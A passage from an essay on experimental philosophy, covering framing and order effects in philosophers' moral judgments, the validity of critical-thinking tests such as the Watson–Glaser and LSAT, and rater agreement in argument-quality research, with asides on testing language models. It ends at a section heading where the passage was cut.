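The framing results are less open to doubt. Participants also read versions of a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. A disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. The alternative wording describes the same options in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 600 people will die for certain, and under the second, there is a one-in-four chance that nobody will die. People choose the second programme far more often when they read about deaths.

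| Study and judgment | Group | First version | Second version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: rated switching and pushing the same (switch first, then push first) | Outside universities | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| | Other academics | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| | Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| 2015: chose the gamble ("saved", then "die") | Other graduates | 43% | 83% | 40 points |
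| | Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |

The 2015 figures come from the first disaster each person read about, before the other wording could influence them. Philosophers' choices differed by 47 percentage points between the two wordings, so at least 47% of them would have chosen differently under the other wording.

One argument that this isn't a mistake doesn't fit the results. The psychologist David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". On that reading, the certain option really is better in the first wording than in the second. But then the wording should have influenced answers about the second disaster as much as answers about the first, and it didn't. Answers about the second were much closer to those given for the opposite wording, as if people were sticking to their earlier choice. Experts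 who know that the puzzle is about exact numbers should also have shown a smaller effect.

### Reflection and specialist knowledge

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that encouraging participants to think harder didn't reduce the order and framing effects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond if someone described the case differently, then made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants did think harder. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first trolley case, and fewer of them rated the two trolley cases the same (39% instead of 54%).

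Specialist knowledge didn't help either. Among the philosophers, 20% claimed expertise on the trolley problem and a related principle, and 40% said they already had a stable opinion on them. Fewer claimed expertise or stable opinions on framing effects. None of these groups showed smaller effects than their colleagues. Professors who specialized in ethics shifted by 30 percentage points on the trolley pair (from 26% to 56%), compared with 10 points for the remaining philosophers. With only 99 specialists and many such comparisons, this is poor evidence that ethicists are worse, but it is no evidence that they are better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study of another group of experts, intelligence analysts, who showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than college students did.

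Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit that the result surprised them. They still doubt that the order of two stories would have changed the judgment of Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose papers helped make the trolley problem famous.

### Other framings

All of this evidence comes from two puzzles, both chosen because earlier studies had shown that people's answers to them shift. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a wider range of biases. Their preregistered experiment gave ethicists and laypeople five moral scenarios, each with a different framing.

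In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers. Carl, on the pier, can divert the shark by making a loud noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Half of the participants rated whether Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For the other half, the sentence ended by mentioning the fisherman's death instead. Another scenario was a version of the disease problem. A third tested whether adding a useless option (a decoy) changes people's choices.

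Overall, the framings affected both groups, somewhat more so laypeople, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant. When each framing was tested separately, only the disease wording significantly affected the ethicists, while laypeople were also affected by whether the shark question mentioned saving or killing. Horvath and Wiegmann count the shark case as a real advantage for philosophers. However, they didn't correct for testing several effects, and they acknowledged in reply to a reader that the shark result wouldn't be significant after such a correction. An effect can also be significant in one group and not in another even if the two groups barely differ. Horvath and Wiegmann would bet on a successful replication, partly because of other evidence that the effect is real in laypeople, but this experiment alone doesn't show that the wording affects ethicists less.

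Another of the five framings was used to retest an earlier finding that philosophers judge a case differently when it is about them rather than someone else. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, asked people about a traveller who can save 19 prisoners by shooting one himself. The traveller was "you" for some participants and a man called Jim for others. Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said that they would be obliged to shoot, and 53% said that Jim would be. Among 62 philosophers the pattern reversed, with 36% for themselves and 9% for Jim. In a trolley case, 89% of philosophers thought that they could permissibly flip the switch, and 64% thought that another man could. Students in an earlier study had shown the opposite pattern.

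Philosophical education probably doesn't reverse the actor–observer bias. Only 49 philosophers answered the trolley question. The percentages fit groups of 27 and 22, and if those were the group sizes, one different answer would have been enough to make the result non-significant. Tobia and colleagues compared the philosophers' answers with student results from *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 2008), which a large replication project in experimental philosophy failed to reproduce in 2018. Horvath and Wiegmann then tested a much larger sample and found no significant effect in either laypeople or ethicists.

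Other reports of fragile judgment have held up no better, including one that the smell of disinfectant changes philosophers' moral opinions. In a blog post titled *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe (2025) distinguishes effects of wording from the supposed effects of barely noticeable cues. He had earlier expected philosophical intuitions to be unstable across situations and groups of people, and he writes in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* that he was "completely caught off guard" when they weren't. So the disease problem, where the framing effect is large and keeps replicating, is probably an extreme case.

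### The expertise defence

Philosophers care about these experiments because they use judgments about cases as evidence. The stopped clock case counts against defining knowledge as justified true belief only if we are right that the person who looks at the clock doesn't know the time. In the 2000s, experimenters showed that students' judgments about such cases varied with order and other irrelevant factors. Many philosophers replied that students' judgments don't matter, a reply that became known as the expertise defence. Kirk Ludwig pointed out in 2007 that nobody distrusts mathematicians because ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite series. Timothy Williamson argued in 2011 that philosophers, like other professionals, should be presumed competent, and that anyone who thinks their training fails has to show it. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087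 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority of them believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training contributes to it.

Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues replied in 2010 that practice produces expert judgment only when people find out quickly and reliably whether they were right. Chess players do, and so do weather forecasters, who see the next day whether it rained. A philosopher who misjudges a case about knowledge may never find out. Colleagues may disagree, but they learned to judge cases in the same way. Proponents of the expertise defence would have to explain how philosophers could improve without this sort of feedback.

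*On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath, 2022) splits the defence into two claims. The first is that philosophers have mastery, meaning their judgments are far better than other people's, as in chess, where a typical international master loses to an average club player less than once in a hundred games. The second is merely that philosophers are immune, or at least more resistant, to irrelevant influences. Horvath concludes that the evidence supports neither claim. Nobody can check philosophers' judgments directly, so he looks for large differences between their verdicts and laypeople's as a sign of mastery, and finds few. For example, 84% of philosophers of language gave the standard answer to a well-known case about what the name "Gödel" refers to, compared with 77% of laypeople.

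I don't think small differences between philosophers' and laypeople's judgments prove much on their own, because both groups could be right. Most people can tell that an ordinary sentence is ungrammatical, and a linguistics professor who agrees with them is still an expert. The experiments on order and wording are better evidence, but they suggest only that philosophers aren't immune to these effects, not that they lack expertise. Horvath notes that even chess masters are subject to certain order effects, and they are still experts at chess.

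### Familiar cases and quick verdicts

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that the early experiments didn't give philosophers and laypeople the same task. A layperson who reads about the trolley case has to form an opinion, but a philosopher who has taught it for years can remember one. A remembered opinion shouldn't depend on the order of the cases, whether or not the philosopher has good judgment. But the philosophers' answers did depend on order. Rini suggests that some philosophers had never settled on an answer, and that others knew their reactions varied and would never have built a theory on them. If so, the experiments recorded the guesses of hesitant philosophers, and using cases as evidence is safe as long as such philosophers keep their guesses out of their theories.

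The 2015 study tested this by asking people whether their opinions were stable, and those who said yes shifted as much as the rest. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers can't tell which of their own opinions are stable. Rini was not convinced, because few professionals like to admit to unstable opinions in their own field, so the "stable" group probably included some who said yes only to avoid embarrassment. A better experiment would pick philosophers who had relied on a particular verdict in print and test them on that verdict.

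Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood raised a different problem in the same journal, *Synthese*. If participants judge each case before reading the next, they may learn something from the first that properly changes their view of the second. Schwitzgebel answered that a specialist is unlikely to learn anything new from another trolley case. He also pointed to the 2012 study, in which participants judged both cases and then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% accepted it if they had read the switch case first, compared with 46% if they had read the pushing case first. They seemed to be adjusting their principles to fit verdicts that the order of the cases had produced.

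This result didn't replicate in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. It would have been the most damaging result, because it concerns how philosophers reason from their verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. Philosophers' views on another principle, about harming people face to face, did depend on whether they had read about pushing or about the trapdoor, so their principles may not be entirely steady. Still, the reply to Horne and Livengood no longer has its best evidence. Their argument doesn't apply to the "saved" and "die" results, which compare people who had seen only one of the wordings.

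A more basic objection is that philosophers don't train to give verdicts in a minute or two. They write papers over months, reply to referees and look for the best case against their own view. Cappelen, in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, denies that philosophers characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence. On this view, they argue for their verdicts about cases, so experiments on quick reactions are irrelevant. Horvath defends this position and adds that philosophers should always argue for their verdicts, even when an intuition is strong.

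This has a weakness as a defence of philosophers' verdicts, because instructions to reflect didn't shrink the effects, and a longer argument may just be a longer rationalization of the first reaction. It is much stronger as a criticism of the test, because the experiments recorded only the number each participant clicked on, not how well they found, judged or constructed arguments. Someone could be swayed by the word "die" and still be excellent at finding the missing premise in an argument about responsibility, just as philosophers who do well on trick questions about bats and balls can be swayed by the wording of the disease problem.

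A perfect score also doesn't require any skill. A participant who rates every action 4 out of 7 shows no order or framing effects. The same is true of a dogmatic utilitarian who considers only the number of deaths, or someone who rigidly opposes all killing. A philosopher who finds both sides compelling is more likely to change their rating, and may understand the problem better than any of these participants. Stability is therefore closer to reliability than to validity. A judgment that changes with the wording can't be tracking the merits of the case very well, but a participant can also give the same wrong answer every time.

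### The same tests on language models

Researchers can't easily measure how much framing affects one person's answers, because someone who has read one wording of a case will recognise the other. One study did show people several versions of a thought experiment about a machine that provides a lifetime of pleasant experiences. It found that 29% of philosophers gave inconsistent answers, though they did somewhat better than laypeople. If a language model can't access earlier conversations, researchers can show it each version of a case in a new conversation and measure how far its answers shift.

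The answers also vary from one run to the next, which is easy to mistake for a framing effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, whatever the wording. If you ask once in each of two wordings, the answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Detecting a framing effect therefore requires asking many times in each wording and comparing the percentages of "yes" answers.

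In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with samples of Americans on moral dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers then reworded the questions so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes not acting. Unlike people, most of the models leaned towards "no" in either case, so their advice could reverse with the wording. The same biases appeared with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. After comparing models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, the researchers concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases.

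The model's lean towards "no" differs from the philosophers' susceptibility to framing, because the word "die" draws attention to something in the case, while a preference for "no" has nothing to do with the case. A grader who read only one of the model's answers, with sensible reasons attached, could not notice this preference.

These models date from around 2024, and the figures are probably no guide to current models, which are much more capable. The classic puzzles would also make a poor test today. Textbooks explain the disease problem at length, so a model can recognise it and give matching answers from memory, although philosophers who knew about framing effects apparently failed to give matching answers. A useful test would need new cases, with equivalent wordings that don't resemble a famous experiment. A model that reads both wordings at once may point out that they describe the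 same choice, which is evidence of capability. Separate conversations are needed to show whether it is disposed to disregard the difference in wording when nobody has drawn attention to it.

Developers could also train a model to give the same answer to every rewording of a question. This would reduce its framing effects and give users steadier advice, but the model could learn this without getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

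## What critical-thinking tests measure

Critical-thinking tests come closer than framing experiments to measuring the skill of telling good arguments from bad. Test takers answer questions about how an argument works instead of whether its conclusion is true, so graders can score the answers without knowing whether the conclusion is true.

The oldest test still in wide use is the Watson–Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which dates from the 1930s and has 80 multiple-choice questions in its full version. According to Possin (2014), in *Critique of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal Test*, employers use it more than any other critical-thinking test in hiring and promotion. Liu, Frankel and Roohr (2014), in *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education*, reviewed it and competing tests for ETS, which runs the GRE.

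The California Critical Thinking Skills Test has 34 multiple-choice questions. It grew out of a project in which 46 experts sought a shared definition of critical thinking and settled on six skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation. The Cornell tests, by the philosopher of education Robert Ennis and colleagues, have one version for schoolchildren (Level X) and another for students and adults (Level Z). The psychologist Diane Halpern's test describes 25 everyday situations and has both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. People taking the Ennis–Weir essay test have 40 minutes to write nine paragraphs assessing the reasoning in a letter. Researchers also use the Logical Reasoning section of the LSAT, where each question has a short argument and five possible answers.

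### Two sample items

The Watson–Glaser has sections on inference, assumptions, deduction, interpretation and the evaluation of arguments. An inference item might begin like this:

> In January a town library stopped fining people for late books and began sending them reminders. Over the next six months borrowers brought back 2,400 overdue books, compared with 900 in the same months of the previous year.

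Test-takers mark each of several conclusions as true, probably true, probably false or false, or say that there are insufficient data:

1. Borrowers returned more overdue books in the six months after the change than in the same months a year earlier.
2. Some borrowers returned books because they no longer had to pay a fine.
3. The end of fines caused more of the extra returns than the reminders did.

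The answer key would be "true", "probably true" and "insufficient data", with one point for each match and no partial credit. The passage doesn't state the second conclusion, so test-takers have to draw on the everyday knowledge that fines deter people. Someone who reasons that the reminders might explain the whole increase will choose "insufficient data" and lose the point.

Specialists disagree in this way about real test items. One item describes a man whom a court keeps fining for opening his pool hall after hours. According to the answer key, it is probably true that staying open is sometimes to his advantage. Four well-known writers on critical thinking, including Ennis, objected that the data are insufficient. Possin agrees with the key on this question but rejects its answer to another question about the same man.

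Possin's main complaint is that studying logic can lower a person's score. In one deduction item, the premises are that all the members of an orchestra enjoy classical music and practise for long hours. The test-taker must decide whether it follows that some musicians who practise for long hours enjoy classical music. According to the answer key, it does. In modern formal logic it does not, because a statement about "all members" can be true of an orchestra with no members. Possin agrees that the key's answer is the sensible one, but a student who has just taken a logic course could easily give the other.

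A worse problem for anyone interested in philosophy is that the instructions for the section on evaluating arguments define "should" as meaning that an action would "promote the general welfare of the people in the United States". On that definition, the fact that a policy violates someone's rights is not in itself a reason against it. The instructions therefore assume a consequentialist view of what should be done, although most philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey did not endorse consequentialism.

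Here is an item in the style of LSAT Logical Reasoning:

> People often feel guilty about breaking a promise even when breaking it was right. A doctor who misses a friend's wedding to treat an injured stranger may feel guilty for weeks. So feeling guilty is no evidence that one has acted wrongly.

Which of these describes a flaw in the argument?

- (A) It relies on the feelings of people who are not experts in ethics.
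- (B) It treats a sign that is sometimes misleading as if it were no sign at all.
- (C) It confuses the causes of guilt with its effects.
- (D) It assumes that people who act rightly never feel guilty.
- (E) It fails to say how badly the stranger was injured.

The answer is B. A ringing smoke alarm is evidence of fire even if toast sometimes sets it off, and guilt would likewise be evidence of wrongdoing if wrongdoers felt it more often than other people. D contradicts the argument, though it is tempting because it mentions the right topic. Test-takers get a point for choosing B and none for any other answer, whatever their reasons.

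This is real philosophical reasoning, and it has a clear answer because it leaves open whether guilt is evidence of wrongdoing. The LSAT item also depends less on background beliefs than the library item does.

### Why a subscale can't diagnose a weakness

Most published reliability figures for these tests measure internal consistency, which is how closely answers to different questions on the same test correlate. Ennis's *Investigating and Assessing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests* averages such figures across studies of the Cornell tests. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports them for two forms of the LSAT section, and the publisher Pearson gives one for the Watson-Glaser on its *Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal* page. The table also includes the Collegiate Learning Assessment+, which combines multiple-choice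 questions with an hour-long written task.

| Test | Score | Internal consistency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson–Glaser | Whole test | 0.83 | Pearson |
| | Subscales | 0.17 to 0.74 | Liu and colleagues |
| California | Developers' figures | 0.68 to 0.70 | Liu and colleagues |
| | Subscales, separate study | 0.21 to 0.51 | Liu and colleagues |
| Cornell Level X | Whole test, average | 0.79 | Ennis |
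| Cornell Level Z | Whole test, average | 0.67 | Ennis |
| | Whole test, 40 graduate students | 0.76 | Ennis |
| | Parts, same 40 students | 0.55 to 0.76 | Ennis |
| LSAT Logical Reasoning | One section, two forms | 0.81 and 0.79 | Cullen and colleagues |
| Collegiate Learning Assessment+ | Whole test | 0.87 | Liu and colleagues |
| | Written task | 0.43 | Liu and colleagues |

Total scores on these tests are reliable enough for comparing groups, but the subscale scores that publishers report to individuals are often too unreliable to show which of two skills a person is better at. Suppose a student scores 40 on "inference" and 50 on "evaluation", on scales with a standard deviation of 10. If each subscale has a reliability of 0.5, about the best figure for the California test, the error in each score has a standard deviation of about 7, and the error in the difference between them has a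 standard deviation of 10. A student who is equally good at both skills will therefore show a gap of 10 points or more about a third of the time.

Subscale scores also tend to rise and fall together, so that subtracting one from the other removes much of the real variation and leaves the noise. If two subscales have the same spread, the reliability of the difference between them is

(average reliability of the two − their correlation) ÷ (1 − their correlation)

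If two subscales each have a reliability of 0.5 and their scores correlate at 0.4, the difference between a student's two scores has a reliability of (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. Five-sixths of the variation in students' apparent strengths and weaknesses would then be error. Raising a subscale's reliability to 0.8 takes four times as many questions if it starts at 0.5, and about fifteen times as many if it starts at 0.21.

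Ennis thinks testers worry too much about internal consistency. Critical thinking has several parts, and somebody can be good at deduction but poor at judging sources, so we shouldn't expect results on all the questions to correlate strongly. He points to the 40 graduate students in the table, for whom the full 52-question test was hardly more reliable than its parts, which have only a few questions each. If every question measured the same thing, the full test would be far more reliable than the parts. However, 40 students are too few to establish much, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of 60 studies that found only one component in the Watson–Glaser. On that test, at least, the subscale scores seem to be several noisy measurements of one thing.

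### Correlations with ability, grades and work

The one thing these tests measure may be general cognitive ability. In a 1997 study summarized by Liu and colleagues, 198 undergraduates took both the Watson–Glaser and the Ennis–Weir essay test. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.37, while the Watson–Glaser correlated with SAT Verbal at 0.43 and the Ennis–Weir at 0.40. Each test therefore correlated slightly more strongly with SAT Verbal than with the other critical-thinking test. If both measured a distinct critical-thinking skill, they should have correlated more strongly with each other.

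Measurement noise doesn't explain why the Ennis–Weir correlates about as strongly with the SAT as with the Watson–Glaser. Noise in the Ennis–Weir essay marks weakens both correlations by the same proportion. Correcting for noise in the other two tests, with reliabilities of 0.83 for the Watson–Glaser and an assumed 0.9 for the SAT, gives correlations of about 0.41 with the Watson–Glaser and 0.42 with the SAT. Halpern's test correlates even more strongly with admissions tests, at 0.58 with SAT Verbal and 0.59 with the analytical part of the GRE.

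Scores on critical-thinking tests mostly correlate with grades at around 0.3, though the correlations vary a lot. Ennis found correlations from −0.02 to 0.60 for Cornell Level Z. The highest was at Cornell University, where he used to teach and where he believes teachers reward critical thinking. That could explain the high correlation, but people can find an explanation like this for almost any correlation after seeing it.

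The evidence on how scores relate to job performance comes largely from interested parties. *Understanding the Relationship Between Critical Thinking and Job Performance* (Ejiogu, Yang and colleagues, 2006), which Pearson copyrighted, compared the Watson–Glaser scores of 84 analysts at a government agency with their supervisors' ratings. The correlations ran from 0.32 to 0.52 after a correction for unreliable ratings. In a separate study of 131 people, those with higher scores on Halpern's test reported fewer of the misfortunes that bad decisions can cause (a correlation of −0.38).

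Liu and colleagues object that neither result shows what the tests add to an ordinary ability test. Suppose a critical-thinking test correlates at 0.4 with job performance. If an ability test correlates at 0.5 with performance and at 0.6 with the critical-thinking test, the ability test alone accounts for 25% of the variance in performance, and both tests together account for less than 27%. Adding the critical-thinking test would barely improve an employer's predictions.

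The closest thing to evidence of added value is a study of 78 dental hygiene students. Their scores on the California test predicted their results in a national licensing examination more consistently than their age, grades or hours of college did, and accounted for 18% of the variance in the case-based part. But the comparison didn't include an ability test. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2009 review which found that researchers with no ties to a test's authors tend to report worse figures for it.

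### What training does to the scores

Huber and Kuncel's *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016) combined 71 research reports from 48 years and found that scores on critical-thinking tests rise substantially over a normal college career. The American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2015) puts the gain at 22 percentile points for a student who starts at the 50th percentile, or about 0.58 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve. This suggests that the tests don't measure only a fixed general ability, since teaching shouldn't raise the scores much if they did.

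Whether college causes the gain is less certain. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) points out that studies that test students when they arrive and again when they leave can't separate the effect of teaching from that of growing up. A 1987 review had already reached that conclusion about the best data of its time. Students also have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count, and Liu and colleagues warn that estimates of learning can change greatly with their effort.

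Huber and Kuncel also looked at nursing degrees, which emphasize critical thinking. Nursing students gained no more than other students. Either the extra teaching doesn't work, or the tests don't measure what it teaches.

Cullen and colleagues got a clearer result from a much more intensive course. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they diagrammed the arguments in philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". They put each claim in a box, with reasons for and objections to it in branches underneath. Premises that belonged together shared a branch, and a dashed border marked an unstated premise. Students practised for at least ten hours a week and received detailed comments on every problem set.

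The seminar students and a control group of 56 other freshmen took one LSAT Logical Reasoning form at the start of the semester and a different one at the end, with the order of the forms randomized. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the control group by 0.5, a gap of 2.1 questions. Cullen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.71, which is this gap divided by the standard deviation of students' improvements. Dividing by the standard deviation of starting scores, which is more usual, gives about 0.5. The control group also started 1.5 questions ahead, which left it less room to improve. After adjustment for starting scores, the gap falls to 1.5 questions, or a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

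That is still a large gain for one semester. The study wasn't randomized, but many students in the control group had wanted to take the seminar when it was full, so an interest in arguments probably doesn't explain the difference. The contribution of the diagrams is less clear, because the control students did no intensive work on arguments of any kind.

In another study, 15 seminar students and 44 students from a large philosophy lecture course read the same texts and wrote essays on the same topics. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay or what the study was about rated the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher. Their advantage on the LSAT questions had been smaller, which suggests that a multiple-choice test can understate what people learn about arguments. But with so few essays, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48 standard deviations, and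 nobody had compared the groups' writing beforehand.

Cullen and colleagues also describe earlier studies of argument diagrams in which students took both the LSAT section and the California test. Their gains were three times as large on the California test. Its two forms share some identical or barely altered questions, so students who take one form and then the other may do better partly because they have seen some of the questions before.

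### General skill or subject knowledge?

John McPeck, a philosopher of education, made a more basic objection in the 1980s. He argued that the tests fail because there is no general skill for them to measure. In his view, people always think critically about something in particular, and each field has its own standards for when doubt is reasonable. Ennis disagrees with McPeck about transfer, because he believes that critical thinking consists of abilities people can take from one subject to another. He doesn't believe that it is a single ability, so his view is consistent with a test whose parts are only weakly related.

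Possin replies that by McPeck's reasoning nobody has ever learned to tie shoes, only leather shoes, tennis shoes and so on. An argument of the form "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P" is valid in every subject, and anyone who can recognize it has a skill that applies in all of them. But someone who learned the rule in one subject may not notice when it applies in another. Most of Patricia Cheng's students didn't notice, and still turned over the wrong cards after a semester of logic.

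The Princeton seminar is better evidence for Ennis, because students practised on philosophy papers and improved on LSAT passages that were very different. Kuhn's finding that five philosophy students argued well outside their own subject also supports Ennis. Lehman and colleagues found that graduate students improved at different kinds of reasoning depending on their field, which supports McPeck. In a 1987 survey of 255 faculty members in six fields, faculty in every field valued some abilities, such as reasoning without all the necessary information, but only the computer scientists gave much importance to the rules of formal logic. The survey did not test whether students' skills transfer, though.

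The psychologist Nathan Kuncel, co-author of the study of college gains, favours subject-specific tests for a different reason. He argues that nobody has shown that general critical thinking differs from what the SAT and GRE already measure. Liu and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that critical thinking is specific to a subject either. For example, nurses might reason badly about bridges only because they know little about them.

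On balance, some skill at analysing arguments seems to transfer, at least after long practice on varied and difficult material. But even if Ennis is right, a high score on the Watson–Glaser is weak evidence of skill at philosophy in particular, because philosophers also need to know which arguments in a debate have already failed, and none of these tests covers that.

### AI systems near the top of the scale

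In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 163 on the LSAT, better than about 88% of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 149, better than about 40%. The test separated those two models easily, but the strongest models now make very few mistakes on questions of this kind.

A test can't rank test-takers who get nearly everything right. Suppose one model answers 97% of the LSAT's Logical Reasoning questions correctly and another answers 99%. On a section of about 25 questions, they will average 0.75 and 0.25 mistakes, and will often tie. A gap of that size would need roughly 375 questions to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. The LSAT's publisher has released many more questions than that, but these are the ones models are most likely to have seen in training.

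Mistakes in the answer key also start to matter. One Watson–Glaser item describes a school system with 52 classes of between 10 and 40 pupils. According to Possin, the keyed answer is that there must be at least 550 pupils, but the correct minimum is 520. A model that has memorized the key therefore scores higher on this item than one that reasons correctly. Ennis and his co-authors allow for reasonable disagreement by treating any score above 85% on the Cornell tests' induction and credibility sections as mastery. By that standard, a difference between 90% and 98% on those sections is not meaningful.

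A high score also means something different for a model than for a person. Ennis argues that a test is valid only in a given kind of situation, and all the validity evidence for these tests comes from people. People who do well on the LSAT can usually also summarize a difficult article and spot a bad argument in conversation. A language model may have trained on thousands of published questions with worked explanations. It could have learned to recognize typical correct options, such as option B in the item about guilt, without becoming equally good at finding the same flaw in an essay.

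People prepare for the LSAT too, but the seminar in the Princeton study didn't drill students on LSAT questions, so their gain is informative. A similar check for a model would use new arguments on an unfamiliar subject and leave out the answer options. If the model then missed flaws it reliably picks from a list, its high score would have depended on the format.

Test-makers can also find out what a correct answer reflects by asking people how they reached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assessment* praises Stephen Norris and Ruth King's test of how well students judge eyewitness and other observation reports. Norris and King interviewed about 100 students about their reasoning and rewrote the questions until correct answers generally came from good thinking. Researchers can read a model's written reasoning for the same purpose, although it doesn't always accurately describe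 how the model reached its answer.

These tests don't show whether a model will use the skill unasked. Almost 8,000 US students took both the California skills test and a companion questionnaire about their disposition to think critically, and the two scores were only weakly correlated. The questionnaire relies on self-report, which may partly explain the weak correlation. Still, it would be rash to infer a model's disposition from a skills test when skills scores are such a poor guide to disposition in students.

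### Work that no item covers

Some of the gaps in these tests come from the multiple-choice format. Ennis lists formulating hypotheses, definitions and good questions among the things his Cornell tests leave out, because they need open-ended answers. He also left out value judgments, because he thought it would be unfair to mark people on their values. Philosophers spend much of their time on arguments by analogy and on the use and abuse of definitions, and Possin notes that the Watson–Glaser covers neither.

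The item about guilt also leaves out the ability to find a better question. Test-takers are given the question of whether guilt is evidence of wrongdoing. A philosopher might think this is the wrong question and ask instead whether people who feel guilty owe anyone an apology, but test-takers can't get credit for doing that.

They also can't draw a new distinction. In the 1970s Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret", which differs from guilt because the driver did nothing wrong, and from a bystander's regret because he was the one driving. If the doctor who missed the wedding feels agent-regret, then the example isn't about guilt and the argument needs a different example. A test item could list this distinction among its options, but then test-takers wouldn't have to do the hard part,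 which is thinking of it.

The item has one sound criticism and four poor ones, so test-takers don't have to decide which objection matters most. A real debate about guilt might include four sound objections, one of which might require a small change of wording while another might refute the whole theory. Philosophers often disagree about how serious each objection is, so an item based on such a debate would have no uncontroversial answer. An essay question would let test-takers weigh the objections, but the score would depend on the marker's judgment.

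## How far people agree about the quality of an argument

Researchers in computational argumentation, a field that builds software to find and assess arguments, have a lot of data on how often raters agree, because they need human ratings to train and test their programs. Most of the arguments they study concern public policy rather than philosophy, but as in philosophy, the raters have no answer key.

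### From judgments to data

To study agreement, researchers need a set of items, a rubric (written instructions that say what each rating means), and at least two raters who can't see each other's ratings. They put the ratings in a table, with a row for each item and a column for each rater, and calculate an agreement statistic.

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) presents a widely used dataset in which three experts rated 320 texts from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 15 dimensions. These included overall quality, effectiveness (whether the text would persuade its audience), reasonableness (whether it helps to resolve the issue) and "global sufficiency" (whether it answers the objections one would expect). In one paragraph, taken from an online debate, the writer wants to ban plastic water bottles because they pollute the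 land and contain only filtered tap water, but would allow them in emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina. The three experts rated the paragraph's effectiveness 3, 1 and 2.

Seven of the researchers had first tried a simpler rubric on 20 comments. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was at most 0.22 on any dimension. They discussed the results and rewrote the rubric. In the main study, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

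Those figures are for whichever two experts agreed most on each dimension. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) gives alpha for all three experts. It was highest for reasonableness (0.45) and overall quality (0.44), and lowest for global sufficiency and appropriateness of language (both 0.17).

The experts' 15 judgments of each text also weren't independent. Their scores for overall quality correlated at 0.86 with reasonableness and 0.81 with effectiveness. When four raters with advanced degrees in linguistics tried the same scheme for *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), they struggled to tell the dimensions apart. The researchers kept only four dimensions and turned the rest into questions to guide the raters.

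### Why the choice of statistic matters

Percentage agreement can be misleading, as the scores for global sufficiency show. All three experts gave the same score to 44.7% of the texts, the highest figure for any dimension, but alpha was only 0.27 even for the two who agreed most. For overall quality, the percentage was almost the same (44.1%), but alpha was nearly twice as high. Few of the texts answer any objections, so the experts gave most of them low scores for global sufficiency, which makes chance agreement high.

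Agreement between two raters out of three is even easier to reach. At least two of the three experts gave the same score to between 87.5% and 98% of the texts, depending on the dimension, but three people picking scores at random would do so for about 78% of them.

Correlation has a different weakness because it ignores differences in how harsh the raters are. Suppose one rater gives four essays 2, 3, 2 and 3, and another gives them 1, 2, 1 and 2. They never give an essay the same score, and their kappa is −0.33, but their scores correlate perfectly. Such a correlation is good enough for ranking the essays, but not for deciding which pass.

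Some researchers prefer statistics that assume less chance agreement when most items get the same rating. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated an AI system's summaries of legal cases and gave nearly all of them high marks. The paper reports values of at least 0.93 for one such statistic, Gwet's AC2, and calls kappa unstable on such data. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* uses an alternative to the usual kappa to argue that peer review is more reliable than most people think. These statistics make sense for estimating whether a second rater would reach the same verdict. But a test of competence has to distinguish good arguments from bad ones, and raters who agree that everything is good haven't shown that they can do that.

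### Ratings from a crowd

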